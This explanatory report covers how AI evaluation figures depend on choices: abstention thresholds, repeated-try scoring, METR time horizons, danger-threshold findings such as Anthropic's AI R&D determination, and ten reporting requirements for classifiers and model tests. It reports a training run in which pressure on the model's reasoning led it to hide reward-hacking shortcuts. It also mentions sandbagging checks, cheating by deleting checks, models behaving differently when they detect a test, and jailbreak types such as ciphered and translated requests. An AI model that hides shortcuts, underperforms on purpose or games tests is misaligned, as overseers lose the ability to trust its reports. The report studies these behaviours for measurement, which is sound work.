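A model may decline more often under a stated scoring rule for reasons unrelated to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. With the threshold at 0.75, the 12 versions declined an average of 20% of questions. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

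With that line in place, the share of questions the models declined fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, although it should have risen. Without the line it fell by 5.5 points, and one version made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions, such as declining a question at a low threshold but answering it at a higher one. A tester who saw only the 91% might have concluded that the models were following the rule.

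The models' poor knowledge of their own abilities can't fully explain this. Moon also showed them an answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If the stated probability is 0.7, for example, a model that follows the rule gives the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstains at 0.9. The 12 versions averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly.

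Larger models do better. The four larger models in the study by Kalai and colleagues declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough to score above zero at the stricter settings. Moon also cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even when told to use a threshold of only 10%.

The decision to abstain can also be made outside the model. Moon estimated the probability that each answer was right from the model's assessment of its own answer, adjusted the estimates using labelled questions, and kept only answers above the threshold. This guarantees that a higher threshold keeps fewer answers. The method beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 0.5 when the labelled questions came from the test itself. But when Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the instruction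 at a threshold of 0.75.

Counting declined answers also requires a judge. Moon used a language model that read the whole reply, and compared this judge with a fixed rule that looked for known correct answers and for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. On 240 random replies, the language model agreed with carefully checked labels 97% of the time and the fixed rule 84%. Two of Moon's hypothesis tests gave different results depending on which method graded the replies.

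### Fewer mentions of shortcuts, but more shortcuts

A rate can improve because a model has stopped showing the behaviour that testers count. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The behaviour was reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without properly doing the task. The training put pressure on the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, where a model may openly mention a shortcut.

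In results quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it openly mentioned fell by only a tenth, from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop therefore reflects a change in how the model wrote about its shortcuts. In a comparable run without visible reasoning for the training to act on, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the pressure on the reasoning caused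 the drop.

Suppose an operator looks for shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning and catches every one that the model mentions. The operator's true positive rate would fall from 88.8% at the start of the run to 63.6% at the end. The number of shortcuts caught would also fall slightly, so an operator who tracked only that number would think the model was improving.

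## What choices lie behind capability scores and findings that a model is below a danger threshold?

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of completing a task on each independent try. It has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries (1 − 0.3^5), but only a 17% chance of succeeding in all five (0.7^5). Its developer could truthfully publish any of the three percentages as the model's score. Capability scores like these measure what a model can do, rather than which requests it refuses. Developers use them to decide whether a model is below a danger threshold, a level of ability at which their own safety rules call for stronger protections.

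### One success, or success every time

Success in at least one of several tries usually matters more for misuse. Someone who asks a model for a program that breaks into computers can run each version and throw away the failures, and an attacker who repeats a forbidden request needs only one answer. For reliability, it matters whether the model succeeds every time. A hospital that has a model copy prescriptions into patient records can't throw away the bad copies, because nobody knows which ones they are.

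Whether a user needs just one success or reliable success depends on whether they can easily recognise a success, so this distinction doesn't always separate criminals from honest users. A mathematician whose software checks proofs needs only one good try, while some crimes require reliability. If an attack takes 20 steps with no second chance at any of them, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete only 36% of its attacks.

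As with repeated attacks, real tries are not independent, because a model tends to fail the same tasks each time. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of how well models interpret satellite images of changing land, reports how often 12 models answered each of 226 questions correctly in three runs. The percentages below come from those counts.

| Model | Average for a single run | Right in all three runs | Right in at least one run |
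|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 85% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87% | 81% | 93% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 19% | 63% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 31% | 19% | 43% |

If GPT-6 Luna's three runs had been independent, with a 40% chance of a correct answer on every question, it would have answered 7% of the questions correctly in all three runs and 79% in at least one. The actual figures are closer together because some questions were easy for it and others were far too hard.

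The ranking also depends on how many of the three runs must be right. Of the 12 models, Opus ranks first if a question counts only when all three runs are right, but Sonnet ranks first if one right run is enough. GPT-6 Luna was well ahead of Qwen on a single run but slightly behind it, by 42 questions to 44, when all three had to be right.

A model can look almost perfect until a test requires consistently correct answers. Suppose a model answers 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% when it must be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question. The share of questions counted as failures rises from 3% to 14%. Some of that rise would come from the variants, which test whether the model can handle a slightly different question as well as whether it gives the same answer twice.

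### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, regardless of how long the model takes. METR also reports an 80% horizon.

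The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR has experts do tasks against the clock, then runs each model about eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve is

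probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*a*),

where *a* describes how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half. Setting it to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives

80% horizon = *h* / 4^(1/*a*).

The 80% horizon is half the 50% horizon when the curve is steep (*a* = 2) and a tenth of it when the curve is shallow (*a* = 0.6).

For recent models, the curve relating success rate to task length is shallow. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was 1 hour 10 minutes. The same curve implies 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. The curve is a poor guide so far from the data, but it shows why "can do 12-hour tasks" is a misleading summary for anyone who needs dependable work.

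The size of one model's lead over another depends on the required success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a 50% horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes and an 80% horizon of 55 minutes. Opus 4.6 was ahead by 82% on the 50% horizon and by 27% on the 80% horizon.

These estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra of METR explains that few tasks were still hard enough to distinguish the best models. In January, METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The same revision of the tasks and testing software raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and lowered the horizon of an early version of GPT-4 by 57%.

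Equal multiples of a model's time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

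METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

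Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticizes METR's chart and makes a similar point with data from real work. Naam converts scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models of 1 September 2026. Naam puts that at 133 times the horizon OpenAI found for its own staff's work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios are still 33 and 41.

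The gap is large enough to matter, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Naam's 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from another index, and METR's tasks are cleaner than office work. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. If a quarter of a company's requests at every length are impossible as written, even a perfect model succeeds only 75% of the time, so it has no 80% horizon, although its 50% horizon may be very long.

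Epoch AI, the research group behind the capability index, also tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that top its index. It is therefore accurate to describe those two models as the best in the world and also as below Epoch's standard.

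### How hard did the testers try?

A model's score depends partly on the help it gets. Testers choose the prompts, the tools, how long the model may reason and how many tries it gets. They also choose the software that lets it act as an agent by running commands and reading the results. They may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task.

METR measured the effect of changing the agent software when it moved from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. On the same tasks, the estimated 50% horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell from 94 to 78 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Much of this could be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap widely. But in a task-by-task comparison, o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher with Vivaria, so a tester using only Inspect would have somewhat underrated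 them.

If a program can check the answers, giving a model 20 independent tries at each problem instead of one can raise its score from 10% to 88% with no change to the model itself.

A low score may therefore show only that the testers did too little. They may have written poor prompts, left out a tool that any real user would have, or failed to get past the model's refusals. Claude Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions dropped from 93% to 56% when its safeguards interfered with a test. Readers can infer almost nothing about its scientific knowledge from that drop. Someone who got around the safeguards, or who stole the model and fine-tuned it not to refuse, could use all of that knowledge.

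The model might also underperform on purpose. METR checked for this when it tested GPT-5 before release, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). It had an AI system review the model's reasoning and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also filled in a checklist meant to show whether anything about the test could make its results misleading. The AI review also found many cases of cheating, so testers have to check successes too.

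Once testers have excluded cheating, a success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that the testers' efforts didn't get it to do so. A finding that a model is *unable* to do something dangerous is therefore convincing only if the testers tried at least as hard as people who might misuse the model would. That standard is hard to meet for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can fine-tune it for years after the test.

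### What 92 questions can show

Scores from small tests also vary by chance. Suppose a model has to choose the better of two research proposals, for 92 pairs in all, and agrees with a panel of experts 60% of the time. If *p* is the measured share and *n* the number of pairs, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4/92) = 0.051.

The 95% interval, about 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 50% to 70%. Guessing would give 50%, so the result is only weak evidence that the model can judge research at all.

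The interval is also too favorable to a model picked because it scored best. If ten models guessed independently, there would be a roughly one in three chance that at least one of them matched the experts on 55 or more of the 92 pairs (about 60%).

When a developer finds that a model is below a danger threshold, the upper end of the interval matters most. Suppose the developer had decided that a model scoring 65% on such a test needed extra protections. A score of 60% is below that cut-off, but the interval includes 65%, so the developer couldn't rule out a true rate that high. With 1,000 pairs, the interval would be 57% to 63%, which excludes 65% and makes the finding much more secure. When a model fails every task, the rule of three gives the upper end of the interval. After failing all 30 independent tasks, a model could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%.

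### How a danger threshold works

Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks that describe the abilities that would worry them and the precautions each would require. The developer picks tests for each ability and a cut-off at which the results call for action. It may set the cut-off below the level it considers dangerous to leave a safety margin, since users may get more out of a model than the testers did, and the next model may be much more capable. The developer usually also judges whether the model has reached the cut-off, sometimes with comments from outside reviewers.

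Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace at which models improve, which the policy defines as two years of baseline-rate progress in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

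The factor of two is a choice, and a lower factor would have changed the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from about late September 2026. A later card, for a Haiku model, gave about 1.7. In its share-offering documents of 2 November, Anthropic still said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

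Both estimates would have met the numerical part of the test if the cut-off had been 1.5. That cut-off would have been reasonable, since a speed-up of 1.5 means 18 months of progress in a year, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. Anthropic would still have had to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI and whether it would continue.

An earlier finding was even closer to the threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that the speed-up was below a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of that version's leading indicators. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote in the private version that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

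No measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls an early warning threshold. Both can be true because of the safety margin. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

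A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic kept its rating for this risk at "low" although its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now scored too high for the tests to show they were below the threshold. The company had to rely more on trends and staff opinion.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A survey of how employees used the model provided little evidence about the risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

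A developer that sets its own threshold can also change it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects the company to modify a threshold, or find another way to ignore the result, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. That may sometimes be sensible, since a developer can set a threshold badly. But it makes a finding of "below the threshold" less informative unless readers can check that the threshold has not changed since before the test.

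### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, in another amendment to its share-offering documents, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because under the policy the company need only "observe or expect" a doubling to meet the threshold, and the system card assessed only one model.

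Five days earlier, METR had published its own estimate of the *observed* speed-up in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speed-up had been 1.3 or 3 times.

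Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025. The table gives the results as reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Brinsa and Lorica, 2026).

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Interval for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 |
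| Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 |

METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the index alone can't show whether the speed-up was above or below two. METR also drew on internal evidence, but readers can't check much of its case because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other companies move faster.

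The result also depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused, which METR tentatively estimates at about 80%. If that share applies to the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone sped up progress to about 1.7 times the earlier pace. The policy requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of a doubling, so 80% would be enough. A stricter policy could require AI alone to double the pace, and by this estimate Anthropic would not yet have reached that threshold.

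In informal polls, employees gave a far larger number, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how this could fit with a doubling of overall progress. Models improve through both better methods and more computing power. For overall progress to double while computing power grows at its usual rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If these contribute equally, progress in methods varies with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find.

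The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker than it looks, because the calculation depends on rough assumptions and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But it shows why "12 times faster" and "twice as fast" needn't conflict. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

It makes sense to let expectations count because benchmark scores measure the results of research done months earlier, and Anthropic admits that it has sometimes noticed an acceleration only after it happened. If it waited for an observed doubling, its precautions might come too late. But a determination based on expectations is harder for anyone else to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how large a speed-up it expected or when, so outsiders can't compare its forecast with what happens.

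## What should an AI evaluation report have to state?

An evaluation report should let readers work out what its figures mean for their own use. Ten pieces of information would have cleared up most of the disputes over police cameras, safety classifiers and AI models. The form each takes depends on whether the report covers a safety classifier, a model's behaviour (such as how often it refuses or gives a forbidden answer) or a model's capabilities.

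| Requirement | Safety classifier | Behaviour test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The event counted and the denominator | Flags per request, session or user | Forbidden answers per attempt or per request | Successes per run or per task |
| 2. The threshold or judge's rule, and when the testers fixed it | The threshold, and the data used to set it | The judge's instructions, and how often people agree with it | The pass mark for a task, and the score that would cause concern |
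| 3. Both error rates at the same setting | True and false positive rates | Attack success and over-refusal | False successes, such as cheating, and failures caused by the test |
| 4. Results at several settings | Three or more thresholds | Different numbers of attempts | Different success rates or computing budgets |
| 5. The expected base rate and what follows from it | Precision, and false flags per day | Harmful answers expected in real traffic | Seldom applies |
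| 6. The test population and the worst result | Harmful requests by attack type, harmless ones by subject | The attack type that succeeds most often | The kind of dangerous task the model does best |
| 7. Attempts and effort allowed | Rewordings per request | Attempts per request, and the attackers' skill and time | Tries, tools, reasoning time and extra training |
| 8. Missing cases | Time-outs, and what the system does after one | Refusals, empty answers and unclear verdicts | Crashed runs, refusals and excluded tasks |
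| 9. Sample sizes and intervals | Harmful and harmless requests, counted separately | Requests as well as attempts | Tasks, and runs per task |
| 10. Whether the tested settings are in use | Version and threshold | Safeguards and standing instructions | Model version, with and without safeguards |

Few of these entries take long to write. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They drafted a sample entry for each of their criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences.

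### What the testers counted, and by what rule

London's police and the press divided the same 34 alerts by different totals and got 0.1% and 81%, respectively. A report should therefore always give both numbers behind a percentage and say what each one counts. A time horizon has no denominator, so for that the report should state the success rate (50% or 80%) and how the testers estimated the time people take.

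Testers who run each task several times should also say whether they averaged the runs, counted a single success as a pass, or required most runs to succeed. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, notes that this choice changes what the test measures.

Second, the report must state the threshold. The Home Office published "over 99% of searches" without one, and that figure was true of settings with very different numbers of errors. The report should also explain how and when the testers chose the threshold. Suppose they set it just above the highest score among 300 harmless requests, which guarantees a false positive rate of zero on those 300. A new request of the same kind still has a one in 301 chance of outscoring all 300, so 10 million such requests would produce about 33,000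 false flags.

The network recommends splitting the test questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% of the rest for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. It describes tuning on the final questions as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Splitting the questions makes the final test smaller, so its score is less precise. If 50 of a benchmark's 200 questions are left for the final run, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with few questions might do better to tune on a different benchmark.

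In a capability test, the equivalent of a threshold is the score at which the developer would start to worry. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In their example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill. If the model then scored 58%, that result would be much weaker evidence if the developer had picked the 60% threshold after seeing it.

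Some tests don't produce a score, such as when a person marks each answer as harmful or harmless, or a program checks whether code runs. The report should then state the rule used to judge the answers, because that rule takes the place of the threshold. If the judge is a language model, the report should also name the model and state how often it agrees with people, since a judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers can make a safe model look dangerous. For a public multiple-choice test, the answer key is enough.

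Experts may also probe a model freely for a week, changing their approach as they learn. A percentage would mean very little here, so the report can instead list what they tried, how long they worked and what they found.

### Both errors, at more than one setting

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a report also needs to state the over-refusal rate. NIST (2025) defines a guardrail violation in tests of AI applications as either releasing prohibited content or withholding permitted content. Testers should still report the two types separately, because a violation rate of 5% could come from releasing dangerous instructions or from refusing to answer homework questions.

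The two rates must also come from the same setting. If a report counts a guardrail's referrals as flags in the true positive rate, it must also count them in the false positive rate.

Capability tests fit this requirement less well because their tasks aren't divided into harmful and harmless ones, but they have two kinds of error of their own. A model may get credit for a task it didn't do, such as by finding the answer file or deleting a check that its program fails, or it may fail a task it could have done because a tool broke. Testers can read a sample of successes and a sample of failures, then report how many of each were genuine. If the model can decline to answer, the report should also count wrong answers separately from questions the model declined.

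A classifier's report should give error rates for at least three thresholds, including the one in use, and preferably the whole curve. One pair of error rates doesn't show how quickly they change as the threshold moves, and in the one-eye iris test a stricter threshold made misses about nine times as common. For a behaviour test, the most useful series is usually the success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts. For a capability test, it may be the score at several computing budgets, because a model's score can still be rising when the testers stop. A guardrail that can only allow, refer or block has two settings to report, one that counts referrals as flags and one that doesn't, while a filter with one fixed rule has a single setting.

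### Thresholds that could help an attacker

Operators may object that publishing a threshold helps people get past it. It can help someone who sees the score of each request, since they can reword a request until it falls just below the threshold. But most users never see a score, and a threshold of 0.70 is of little use to them without one. Publishing error rates is safer still, because an operator could give the rates at settings A, B and C and keep the threshold values private.

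The weakest attack type is more sensitive, since naming it tells attackers where to start. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. The developer must also say specifically what it has withheld, so readers at least know that the information exists.

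Readers then have to trust the independent body, which is easier to justify when that body can disagree in public, as METR did over Anthropic's research speed-up. Confirmation only that somebody received the file would be worth much less. Habit is also not a good enough reason to keep ordinary thresholds secret, since the Metropolitan Police publishes the threshold for its cameras.

### What the rates would mean in use

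The classifier in the earlier example of 10 million requests had a precision of only 1.9%. Readers can't calculate precision from the two error rates alone, because it also depends on the base rate, which they usually don't know. The operator can estimate the base rate better and should publish the estimate, its source, and the expected number of right and wrong flags.

The estimate of the base rate will often be rough. Staff would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen requests to find 30 harmful ones at a base rate of one in 10,000. An operator who can't review that many can report the precision at a low, a middle and a high base rate. A supplier whose customers have different users should do the same.

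If a behaviour test uses prompts picked for their difficulty, as OpenAI's does, the report should include a second estimate for ordinary traffic or a warning that none exists.

The base rate rarely matters in a capability test, because the test isn't a search for rare targets. It does matter when people use the capability for detection. For example, if a model looks for security flaws in software, the programmers who have to check its findings will want to know how many are real.

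### Who or what was tested, and how hard the testers tried

The police database software had a far higher false positive rate for Black volunteers than for White ones, which its overall rate didn't show. The sixth requirement is therefore that a report describe the test population and give the worst result within it. For a classifier, this means its results for the attack type it misses most often among harmful requests and for the subject or language it wrongly flags most often among harmless ones. In a test of whether a model is dangerous, the worst result is its *highest* score, so the report should include a high score on one kind of laboratory task even if the average over ten kinds is low. Results by demographic group are relevant to a model that ranks job applicants but not to a chemistry benchmark.

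The worst result among many attack types can be high by chance. Suppose 20 attack types each have a true success rate of 5%, and testers try each one 100 times. There is nearly a three in four chance that at least one type will succeed nine times or more, which would make it look unusually dangerous in the report. It helps to publish the results for all 20 types and to test the worst one again on new data.

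Readers can judge a test better if they see some of its questions. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to include at least one question with a sample answer, and to say whether the example is typical. Developers may redact dangerous details as long as readers can still tell how difficult the question is.

Seventh, the report should state how much effort went into the evaluation, including the number of attempts, the time and skill of the people involved, and the resources available to the model. One study gave an attack method 392 tries and the method it was compared with only one, so readers couldn't tell which was better. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also wants testers to record which company's servers ran the model, because providers can serve the same model with a shorter memory or in a compressed form that performs worse.

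The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and sets a standard for the effort. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign it must use methods that are at least state of the art and match what people misusing the model could do. That might mean allowing more computing time, adding tools or fine-tuning the model. A specialist can judge whether the effort met such a standard from a report that lists it, but not from a score alone.

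Effort doesn't apply where nobody tries again. If an operator runs a classifier over last month's harmless messages, there are no attempts to count.

### Missing cases and chance

Leaving out unreadable security camera frames can turn a true positive rate of 63% into 90%. AI tests can also lose cases to refusals, crashes, time limits and answers that the judge can't classify. The report should state how many of each there were and how the testers counted them. Sometimes it can also give the range of results from counting them all as failures to counting them all as successes. Suppose a model completes 700 of 1,000 tasks, fails 260 and runs out of time on 40. It completed 72.9% of the tasks that finished, and the range is 70% to 74%, so how the testers count the unfinished tasks hardly matters. It would matter a great deal with 300 unfinished tasks, because the range would be 30 percentage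 points wide.

The right way to count a classifier's time-outs depends on what the operator's system does next. A time-out on a harmful request is a miss if the system lets the request through, and a time-out on a harmless request is a false positive if the system blocks it.

The ninth requirement is to report sample sizes and intervals. It comes from results such as the British police test, which found no false positives but was still consistent with a false positive rate of about one in 1,300. A classifier's report should count harmful and harmless requests separately, since 100,000 harmless requests don't make a true positive rate based on 50 harmful ones more precise. When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

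Repeated runs need more care, because there are two sources of chance: the tasks the testers happened to choose, and the luck of each run. With *n* tasks and *k* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*),

where *B* is the variance between tasks in the model's chance of success and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task. The standard error is the square root of this sum. Extra runs reduce only the second term.

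Two agents that both score 70% on 100 tasks show the difference. One always solves the same 70 tasks, so *W* is zero, *B* is 0.21 and the standard error is 4.6 percentage points however often the testers repeat the test. The other has a 70% chance of solving each task, so *B* is zero, *W* is 0.21 and the standard error falls from 4.6 points with one run to 1.4 with ten. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses this contrast to argue that reports should show how results vary between runs of each task. An operator can avoid giving the first agent the 30 tasks it always fails, but can't predict which tasks the second will fail.

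These standard errors apply to similar tasks in general. On those exact 100 tasks, the first agent's score is 70%, with no uncertainty. NIST makes the same distinction in its statistical guidance, AI 800-3, and gives an interval for each meaning. A report should state which interval it uses. An interval is unnecessary when the claim is only about what happened, such as the number of false alerts last year.

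### Whether anyone uses the tested settings

Finally, the report must identify the version and settings tested and compare them with those in use. The ACLU and Amazon tested the same software at different thresholds, and police customers could use either.

A developer often has to test an early version of a model to finish before the release date. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer then estimate how much more capable the released version is. They also recommend testing with and without safeguards, because the result without safeguards approximates what a user could do after bypassing them. They note that the model sometimes scores lower without safeguards, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also damages its abilities.

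Even identical settings may not produce identical behaviour, since models sometimes act differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to report any sign of this in what the model writes, and warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

Figures also go out of date. When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August, the rates from Fable 5's launch no longer described the product. A report should list the changes that would make its figures obsolete, such as a new threshold, and the operator should announce any such change when it makes one. The requirement doesn't apply to a research model that nobody uses. If anyone can download a model's weights, each user chooses the settings, so the developer can report only what it tested.

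### A short figure that keeps its conditions

Few readers will go through ten entries, and a buyer comparing products needs something brief. A single sentence can still hold both errors, the setting, the worst result and what to expect in practice. For a classifier it might be:

*At the threshold in use, the classifier flagged 89% of harmful test requests (72% of the hardest type) and 0.5% of harmless ones; if one request in 10,000 is harmful, about 98% of its flags will be wrong.*

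A behaviour test needs the number of attempts instead of a threshold:

*With its safeguards on, the model gave a forbidden answer to 24 of 200 harmful requests within ten attempts each, and refused 15 of 500 harmless ones.*

For a capability test in which the model never succeeded, the sentence should include the upper bound:

*With five tries per task and no safeguards, the model completed none of 60 tasks, so it might still complete up to 5% of similar ones.*

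Each of these is longer than "99% accurate", but a newspaper could print any of them.

### Rewriting "blocks 99% of harmful requests"

The first of those sentences summarises an invented report. Suppose a supplier advertises a classifier that "blocks 99% of harmful requests". A complete version of the claim could read as follows, in the same order as the requirements.

1. A flag is a request that scores at or above the threshold. The operator sends flagged requests to a weaker model. All rates are shares of requests.
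2. The threshold is 0.70. The supplier chose it on separate data, before running the test, to flag about 0.5% of harmless requests. Three reviewers decided which test requests were harmful.
3. At 0.70, the classifier flagged 1,780 of 2,000 harmful requests (89.0%) and 200 of 40,000 harmless ones (0.5%).
4. At 0.90, it flagged 1,640 harmful requests (82.0%) and 40 harmless ones (0.1%). At 0.50, it flagged 1,900 (95.0%) and 1,200 (3.0%).
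5. The operator expects one request in 10,000 to be harmful. In a month with 10 million requests, the classifier would flag 890 of the 1,000 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, a precision of 1.7%. If harmful requests were half as common, precision would be 0.9%, and if they were twice as common, 3.4%.
6. The supplier wrote 500 harmful requests of each of four types. The classifier flagged 495 of the plain ones (99%), 470 presented as fiction (94%), 455 translated into less common languages (91%) and 360 written in a cipher (72%). The harmless requests came from a random sample of real traffic. The classifier flagged 120 of the 2,000 about biology (6.0%) and 80 of the other 38,000 (0.2%).
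7. These results are for one attempt per request. When testers could reword each harmful request up to ten times, at least one version got through for 780 of the 2,000 (39%).
8. The supplier dropped 60 other requests because the reviewers disagreed about whether they were harmful. Another 12 harmful requests timed out. The operator's system lets such requests through, so they count among the 220 misses.
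9. The 95% intervals are 87.6% to 90.4% for harmful requests, 68% to 76% for those in a cipher, and 0.43% to 0.57% for harmless requests.
10. The supplier tested version 3.2 in September 2026 with the threshold and time limit that the operator uses. It will repeat the test and announce the results if any of these change.

The advertised 99% was correct for plain requests, which are the easiest type. "Blocks" was wrong, because flagged users still get an answer.

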